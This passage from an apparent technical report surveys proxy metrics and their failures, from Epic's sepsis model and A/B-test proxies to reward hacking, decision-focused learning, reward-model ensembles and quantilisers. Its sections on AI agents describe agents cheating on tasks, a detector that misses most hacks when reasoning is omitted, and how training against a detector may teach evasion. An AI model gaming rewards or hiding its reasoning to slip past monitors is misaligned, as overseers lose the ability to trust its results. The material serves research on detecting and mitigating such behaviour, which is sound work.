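Internal auditors can miss the same problems as the people who built the system, so the next step is to let outsiders test it on their own data. The best-known case is a model from Epic Systems that warns doctors when a patient is likely to have sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Fifty-six percent of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's software for patient records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

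In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had not supplied any of the model's development data. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised an alert for 18% of patients but caught only 33% of those with sepsis, where random alerts would have caught 18%. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, so doctors had to examine eight patients to find one case (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Many of the patients the model caught were already getting treatment. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

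The two AUROCs differ largely because Epic and Singh's group measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh's group used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out late alerts. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic's model had learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but a warning is most useful before they recognise it.

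Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the same model three times, changing only which of its predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
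| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. Before any of these orders, an alert was no more informative than picking patients at random. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent performance came from decisions doctors had already made. Less data is also available for early predictions, which may explain some of the decline. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 over 922,754 cases, with very large differences between hospitals.

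Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It is a different kind of model, built from boosted trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, with the cut-off at each site set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

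| Site | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Cut-off score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the AUROC in outside tests mostly matched or exceeded the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old model reached only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new model still reached 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis were counted. The outside tests could therefore confirm good performance as well as reveal poor performance.

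Even so, a hospital can't just copy another's settings. Michigan needs a cut-off of 14 to match the recall that Emory gets with 37, and using 37 in Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of cases. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises ignoring the model's scores at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and if they are counted as missed, recall there is about 42%. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the old version.

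### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Technology companies run enough A/B tests to check a proxy against past results. They call the outcome they care about most the *north star*. It might be the number of people who use the product each day, which moves slowly and varies a lot by chance, whereas a proxy such as clicks reacts faster. To judge the proxy, an analyst needs to compare each test's effect on it with the same test's effect on the north star, across many tests.

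Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *measured* effect, which is all a team sees, and the *true* effect on the north star. Let $\Delta_N$ and $\Delta_P$ be the true effects of a change on the north star and the proxy, and let $\hat\Delta_P$ be the measured effect on the proxy. Then

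$$\operatorname{corr}(\Delta_N,\hat\Delta_P)=\frac{\operatorname{corr}(\Delta_N,\Delta_P)}{\sqrt{1+\Xi/\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_P)}}$$

where $\Xi$ is the variance of the measurement error, which shrinks in proportion to the number of users. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. In this invented example, $\Xi/\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_P)$ in the small experiment is 8 for the first proxy and 1 for the second.

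| Proxy | True correlation with the north star | Quality, small experiment | Quality, 16 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related but noisy | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Loosely related but precise | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The true correlation is hard to estimate because the errors in the two measurements are related. If the new version happens to get more of the active users, both clicks and daily use look better, whatever the change does. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects had a correlation of 0.2, while the errors had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance, so the measured effects had a correlation of 0.53. They fit a statistical model to separate the true effects from the errors. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simpler remedy, which is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the proxy in one half and the north star in the other.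 An analyst can also shuffle the labels that record which version each user saw. This removes any real effect, so any remaining correlation comes from shared noise.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 past experiments with a recommendation system, combining three hand-picked metrics into one proxy. On held-out experiments, the proxy's quality was 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single metric. The gain over the earlier method is real but small, since under the group's assumptions the proxy and the north star move in the same direction about 60% of the time at a quality of 0.302 and 59% at 0.279. But these percentages cover all experiments, including the many in which neither effect is large enough to matter.

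In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) describe a method from Google that treats sensitivity and agreement with the north star as separate aims. Across 70 metrics in more than 300 experiments, they found that the metrics that most often gave a significant result tended to agree least with the north star. They searched for *Pareto optimal* combinations of metrics, where no change in the weights would improve one property without worsening the other, and chose one as their proxy. They then tried it on over 500 experiments from the following six months.

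The proxy gave a significant result 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star showed a significant effect, the proxy detected it 72% of the time and never in the wrong direction, while the short-term north star detected it about 40% of the time. In other analyses, the group found significant results in opposite directions in under 1% of experiments. "Long-term" here means only the last week of a 30-day experiment, so a reversal as slow as the one at Facebook would not have shown up.

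Zito and colleagues recommend a *holdback*, a group of users who get none of the changes launched on the strength of the proxy. If the launches helped, the north star should be higher for everyone else than for the holdback. They also refit the proxy every five to six months. *PROXIMA* (2026) adds a method for finding the segments in which an existing proxy fails even if it works overall.

A proxy can agree with most past decisions and still miss many of the rare cases that matter, just as a fraud model can be accurate overall and miss much of the fraud. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data at Netflix with results after 63 days, for 1,098 versions of the product. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But the early predictions identified only 65% of the versions that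 deserved a launch according to the 63-day results, and only 79% of the versions they recommended deserved one. These figures imply that at most about one version in ten deserved a launch, so a rule that never launched anything would have been right at least 90% of the time.

Running a larger experiment can increase the errors caused by a flawed proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, simulated decisions about changes that have no effect on the north star. A test on the north star wrongly approves 5% of them. A test on the proxy alone approves more, and its error rate grows with the number of users, because a larger experiment detects smaller movements of the proxy that are unrelated to the north star. With Chou's settings and a true correlation of 0.8, the rate works out at about 28% with 1,000 users in each group and 45% with 20,000.

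Chou's solution is a weighted average of the proxy and the north star that gives the north star more weight in larger experiments. In 15 Netflix tests with clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star, the best weight on clicks was 52% for a typical test with 5 million users in each group, and about 10% with 25 million.

All these methods assume that future experiments will resemble past ones. Sigerson and colleagues give an example of how this assumption can fail. Suppose people who return within seven days also tend to be active two months later. A team that wants to raise the seven-day figure could send everybody a notification every seven days. The proxy would rise, but the old correlation would no longer be a good guide to later activity, because it came from changes that brought people back for other reasons.

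### Detecting reward hacking in AI agents

AI agents produce long records of their work, called transcripts or trajectories, which contain their reasoning, their commands and the computer's output. A developer who can't verify every result can instead check the transcripts for signs of cheating. A large language model can judge each transcript, but this is expensive at scale.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a much smaller network on a laptop, using Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' transcripts from computer tasks. Some agents had successfully cheated as instructed, some had been told to cheat but had not, and some had simply solved the task. Removing transcripts that gave the instructions away left 7,114, about a third of them hacks. The group kept 690 of these for testing, and no task appeared in both the training and the test data.

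| Detector | Input | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Whole transcript | 0.95 | 83% |
| Language-model judge | Whole transcript | 0.95 | 71% |
| Small network | Reasoning removed | 0.62 | 9% |
| Small network, retrained this way | Reasoning removed | 0.76 | 23% |
| Language-model judge | Reasoning removed | 0.92 | 44% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it comes from Terminal-Wrench's own tests, which left out agents that received the instructions but did not cheat. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the small network costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per transcript as the judge, which is useful for screening large numbers of transcripts.

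When hacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained a hack, the network would catch 83 of them and raise 495 false alarms, a precision of 14%. All the hacks in the data also came from agents that had been prompted to cheat, and an agent that cheats without being prompted may leave different traces. The group used a language model to find leaked instructions when cleaning the data. They acknowledge that they did not check a random sample by hand, so they don't know how many leaks remain in the transcripts the model passed.

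Another approach is to improve the judge's instructions using earlier runs whose true results are known. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, started from transcripts whose results a program had verified, for example by inspecting the database after a customer-service task. They repeatedly rewrote the instructions to make the judge's verdicts agree better with those results, but did not change the judge itself. They then applied the final instructions to new tasks without further changes.

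The group cares most about *false passes*, in which a judge approves a run that failed. For example, a polished closing message can hide a booking that never went through. A false pass may put a broken agent into use, while a false fail usually means only another attempt. On the customer-service tasks, the false-pass rate fell from 17.3% with a standard judge to 11.5%. This is a cut of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. It is consistent with a drop from nine false passes to six among 52 failed runs.

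These three runs also account for the whole difference in overall agreement between the two judges, which the paper reports as not statistically significant ($p=0.248$). If neither judge were better, three disagreements would all favour the same judge a quarter of the time. On a set of shopping tasks, the judge with the new instructions ranked results slightly better, but the standard judge's scores were closer to the true ones. Tying a judge to verified outcomes is sensible, but the evidence that it reduces false passes is still weak.

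### When the detector becomes a target

Once a detector works, it is natural to use it in training and penalise whatever it flags. If $\hat r(y)$ is the proxy reward for an output $y$ and $d(y)$ is the detector's score, the new objective is

$$\hat r(y)-\lambda\,d(y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A model can raise this number by no longer cheating. It can also raise it by cheating in ways that get a low detector score. The objective doesn't distinguish between the two, so training may favour whichever is easier to find. The detector has become part of the proxy, and its errors are now worth exploiting. Wang and colleagues call the wider process *evaluator–policy co-adaptation* and argue that it often makes an evaluator's blind spots permanent instead of removing them.

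The detector from Belenky and colleagues shows that the second route could be easy. It catches 83% of hacks when it has the agent's reasoning and 9% when it doesn't, so an agent could escape most of the penalty by leaving out its reasoning, without changing its actions. Nobody has yet trained an agent against this detector, so it isn't known whether one would learn to do this.

Adding a metric to the objective can improve a system, but that metric can then no longer serve as independent evidence that the system works. Zito and colleagues added several metrics known to correlate with the north star to Google's machine-learning systems, and they report that this directly improved users' long-term experience. Google could still use the north star to check whether the systems worked.

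Unless people also check a sample of unflagged runs, they can't tell whether an agent has stopped cheating or learned to evade the detector. Suppose an agent cheats in 20% of its runs, and the detector catches 83% of those and falsely flags 5% of the rest. It then flags about 21% of all runs. If training teaches the agent to omit its reasoning but the agent cheats just as often, the share of flagged runs might fall to about 6%, which would make the problem look nearly solved. Yet if people verified the results of 100 randomly chosen unflagged runs, they would find cheating in about 19.

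## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

An engineer who has found a gap between objective and outcome can change what the optimiser works on or limit how strongly it optimises. Moving the cut-off, stopping training early and penalising KL divergence require the fewest resources. The other remedies need extra computation, extra labels or an existing, acceptable way of behaving.

### Training on the cost of the decision

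Many companies feed forecasts into a planning program. A delivery firm, for example, predicts the travel time on each road, and a route planner then finds the quickest route according to those predictions. Operations researchers call this *predict-then-optimise*. Let $c$ be the list of true costs, $\hat c$ the forecast, and $w^*(\hat c)$ the plan that would be cheapest if the forecast were right. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed grading a forecast by the extra cost it causes:

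$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c,c)=c\cdot w^*(\hat c)-c\cdot w^*(c)$$

Suppose route A takes 20 minutes and route B takes 22.

| | Route A | Route B | Sum of squared errors | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 22 | 21 | 5 | B | 2 |
| Second forecast | 30 | 40 | 424 | A | 0 |

The first forecast is far more accurate but leads to the worse route, because its errors, though small, reverse the order of the two routes.

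A perfect forecast would be best under either measure, but the choice of loss matters when the model is too simple to get everything right. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with two routes whose costs rise along curves as a single feature increases, and a model that can only fit straight lines. The least-squares lines follow the 20 data points closely but cross in the wrong place, so the planner picks the wrong route for a range of cases. Lines trained on decision cost look nothing like the data, but they cross where the routes tie, so the planner makes no mistakes on the training examples.

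Training on this loss runs into the same obstacle as training on the error rate. As *PolyStepOR* (2026) points out, the plan stays the same under most small changes to the forecast, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a convex surrogate called SPO+. In the example, let $\Delta$ be the number of minutes by which B is really slower than A, and $\hat\Delta$ the number according to the forecast. SPO+ is then

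$$\max(0,\ \Delta-2\hat\Delta)$$

It gives the first forecast a loss of 4 and the second a loss of 0. The loss is zero whenever the forecast puts the better route ahead by at least half its real lead.

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on simulated journeys across a small road grid, again with linear models, and made the true relationship progressively less linear. When it was close to linear, least squares did as well as SPO+ or slightly better. As it became less linear, SPO+ generally did better. With 5,000 training examples, however, a random forest, which can fit curves, did about as well as SPO+. An engineer with plenty of data may therefore be able to change the model instead of the loss.

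Recent theory supports this pattern. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, prove that training on decision cost makes large losses less likely when the model is clearly wrong, and that ordinary fitting can do better when the model is nearly right. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, find that ordinary fitting gives better decisions when the model's built-in error is much smaller than the noise from limited data, and that training on decision cost does when the error is much larger. When the two are similar, either method can do better.

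Ordinary training has an advantage with a good model because it uses all the information in the data. Mo Liu (2026), in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains that the decision loss filters out much of this information, since many different forecasts lead to the same plan. More data reduces the error from noise but not the error from a model that is too simple. A firm that keeps the same simple model might therefore do better with ordinary training at first and with the decision loss later. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) mentions a delivery-routing study that found no advantage for the decision loss and attributed this to having fewer than 200 examples. But *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) found the largest advantage when data were scarcest, so the amount of data alone doesn't determine which method is better.

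The best evidence from outside simulations comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health advice to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers. Many of them stop listening, and health workers can call only a few each week. A network predicts how each woman's listening will change with and without a call, and a planner uses the predictions to decide whom to call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 9,000 participants to three equal groups. Two groups each received 300 calls a week for six weeks. An ordinarily trained network was used to choose whom to call in one, and a network trained on decision quality was used in the other. The third group got no calls and lost 1,765 weeks of listening. Calls chosen using the ordinarily trained network prevented 10% of that loss, compared with 31% for the network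 trained on decision quality.

The size of the difference is uncertain because results vary widely between trials. In an earlier trial with 23,003 participants, the ordinary method had prevented 32% of the loss. Listening is also only a proxy for health. Verma and colleagues report that a later study found improvements in health behaviour, but it compared women who received calls with similar women who did not, so it tested the calls rather than the training method.

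Training on decision cost takes a lot of computation because most methods have to solve the planning problem repeatedly during training. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) notes that these problems are often NP-hard or worse. According to the 2023 survey, solving the problem for only 5% of the predictions is often enough, which removes most of this computation. Training on decision cost may also make the forecasts useless for anything else. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), the methods that made the lowest-cost decisions had larger squared errors than ordinary training. A dispatcher who wants to tell a customer when the van will arrive still needs an ordinary forecast. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) combines the gradients of the prediction and decision losses, mainly to make training more stable.

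### Staying close to known behaviour

Decision-focused training requires someone to know the true cost of each past decision. In reinforcement learning, designers often have only a proxy for the true reward, and they usually choose it because it seems to work for the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a *base policy*, such as the way people normally drive. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

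In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars influenced the traffic around them. The cars were trained to maximise average speed, a proxy for the true reward, which was a short total commute. In normal driving, a higher average speed means a shorter commute. But the trained cars blocked a motorway's on-ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway go faster while everyone behind them waited.

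This definition is much less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which nearly every proxy is hackable. Under this definition, whether a trained policy counts as reward hacking also depends on the base policy. If the base policy is poor, a trained policy can fall far below its peak without counting as reward hacking.

The remedy is to penalise states and actions that are rare under the base policy. Let $\mu$ be the new policy's distribution over states and actions, and $\mu_0$ the base policy's. The *chi-squared divergence* is

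$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right]$$

Measure the proxy $P$ and the true reward $G$ in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, $P-rG$, then has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the mean of this part by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues:

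$$\text{gain in } G\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\text{gain in } P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Suppose the new policy keeps only the share $q$ of the base policy's actions with the highest proxy scores. Each remaining action becomes $1/q$ times as likely, so $\chi^2=1/q-1$. If the proxy is normally distributed and $r=0.9$, the theorem gives these results, in standard deviations.

| Actions kept | $\chi^2$ | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Gain if both are jointly normal |
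|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Top 20% | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Top 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| Top 5% | 19 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

The guarantee is best at about the top 20% and disappears soon after the top 5%. The last column shows how conservative the guarantee is, because the true reward would keep rising if the errors were well-behaved.

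The usual KL penalty is weaker than a chi-squared penalty against extreme behaviour because it grows only with the logarithm of $\mu/\mu_0$. Under Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed rewards, a policy could exploit the proxy once in 10,000 answers with a KL divergence of 0.002 nats, but its chi-squared divergence would be about ten million.

The new penalty counts the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked similar action by action, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two ways of counting differ for agents that take many steps, but are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer.

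The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (traffic and glucose in thousands).

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
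| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks, but its benefit beyond that varied a lot. It achieved 86% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the glucose task but only 11% in the pandemic task, where the best policies presumably behave very differently from the base policy. For the chatbot, it beat the KL penalty by less than the KL penalty's results typically varied between runs.

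These results also use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. Designers who can't tune the strength this way have to rely on the theory and make it proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. To estimate $r$, they need at least a sample of true outcomes under the base policy. Training also needs a second network that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, because the divergence over states can't be calculated directly.

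### Using several reward models

A developer can also be cautious about the proxy itself. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes this approach within Laidlaw and colleagues' framework. For language models, developers more commonly train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting points, and trust a high score only if the models agree. Suppose an answer deserves a score of 5 but exploits a quirk of one model, so five models give it 9, 5, 4, 6 and 5. The average is 5.8 and the lowest score is 4. A policy trained on the lowest score gains nothing from exploiting a quirk of a single model. A milder version subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average.

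Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested both versions in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024). They used Gao and colleagues' set-up, in which a larger reward model stands in for human judges, and also ran tests with a quarter of the labels wrong. With best-of-n sampling, the cautious scores almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved the final result by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

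*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, but some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every model in the ensemble made similar mistakes. For example, if annotators tend to prefer answers formatted as lists, all the models can learn to overrate lists, and their agreement then makes the scores look more reliable than they are.

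Simple statistics show why adding more models doesn't solve this. If the errors of $k$ models have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, averaging the models leaves a share

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

of the variance. With $\rho=0.5$, five models leave 60% and a thousand still leave 50%. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help with the rest, because the models don't disagree about errors they share.

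Training and running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better if the models also differ in their *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Their errors are then less alike, but each model needs its own pretraining, the stage that takes the most compute.

### Selecting less hard

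With ensembles and penalties, the optimiser still maximises a score. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random among high-scoring options instead. A *quantiliser* starts with a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, for example the actions a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top-scoring ones that together hold a share $q$ of the probability under $\gamma$, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its probability under $\gamma$. With $q=1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

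Its main attraction is a limit on harm that holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Let $h(a)\ge0$ be the hidden cost of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the quantiliser's probability of choosing it. Each action in the top share has probability $\gamma(a)/q$ and all others have probability zero (an action on the boundary falls in between), so $Q(a)\le\gamma(a)/q$ for every action. Multiplying by $h(a)$ and adding up gives

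$$\mathbb E_Q[h]=\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,h(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb E_\gamma[h]$$

With $q=0.01$, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If a person causes a $1 million loss once in a million actions, the expected cost per action is $1 for the person and at most $100 for the quantiliser. A maximiser has no such limit, because if the disastrous action had the highest proxy score, the maximiser would choose it every time, at a cost of $1 million per action.

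Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most $n$ times its probability in a single sample. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore raises the expected hidden harm at most 100-fold. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no comparable limit.

A quantiliser limits the harm from proxy errors that make strict selection backfire, but it gives up some improvement when the errors are harmless. In the earlier example with a normally distributed goal and error, choosing from the top 1% instead of the top millionth reduces the average goal value by almost half. In the example with power-law errors, the same choice avoids most of the decline that stricter selection causes.

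The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour already carries a serious risk, 100 times that risk may be intolerable. The bound also weakens when an agent quantilises each step separately, because a harm that requires two particular actions in a row can become $100^2$, or 10,000, times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but the designer then needs a base distribution over plans.

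### Refreshing the proxy

All these limits leave the proxy unchanged. The alternative is to collect new outcome data as the system improves and retrain the proxy on it. This helps because optimisation moves the system towards cases that were rare in the original data, which is where the proxy's mistakes now matter.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 from the original language model has a flaw that the reward model scores too highly. A set of 10,000 comparisons covers 20,000 answers, of which only about two have the flaw. After optimisation, the flaw appears in 20% of answers, so 100 new comparisons of the optimised model's answers include about 40 flawed ones. This gives the reward model a much better chance of learning to score them lower.

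Training against the corrected reward model may expose another flaw, so the developer has to pay for new labels in every round. It is hard to say how many rounds are worthwhile. Under the scaling law by Aouad and colleagues, extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, but the law assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which answers to compare. Refreshing breaks this assumption, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

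Labels are most useful for improving decisions where the options are nearly tied. In Mo Liu's example, one of two routes always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature $x$ between 0 and 8. The routes tie near $x=1$, so new data between 0 and 2 improve the decisions most, while data above 4 mainly improve the forecast where the choice is already clear. As in the bank's audits, part of the budget should still go to random checks, which can reveal mistakes far from the tie.

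New labels also have to measure the outcome more accurately than the old ones. If a bank's investigators miss most transfer fraud, the bank has to pay for a different measurement, such as asking customers. Some outcomes take years to appear, and fraudsters may have changed their methods by then.

### Which remedy fits which gap

| Gap | Remedy | Main price | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between training loss and decision | Train on decision cost | Repeated planning during training, less accurate forecasts | The model is nearly right already |
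| Between scores and cut-off | Move the cut-off | Known error costs or labelled cases | The scores rank cases badly |
| Between label and outcome | Measure the outcome and retrain | New labels, often slow and expensive | The new labels have the same omissions |
| Between proxy and goal under strong selection | Penalise unfamiliar behaviour, stop early or use a quantiliser | Improvement given up | Known behaviour is already harmful |
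| Between proxy and goal under strong selection | Use an ensemble | Several reward models instead of one | The models share their errors |
| Between proxy and goal under strong selection | Refresh the proxy | New labels in every round | The outcome appears too late |

An engineer who suspects several gaps should check the labels first, because most of the other remedies assume they are correct. If a bank's records omit most transfer fraud, training on decision cost will minimise only the recorded losses. The models in an ensemble trained on those records will all give transfers low fraud scores, and a quantiliser based on the bank's current practice will keep checking mostly card payments.
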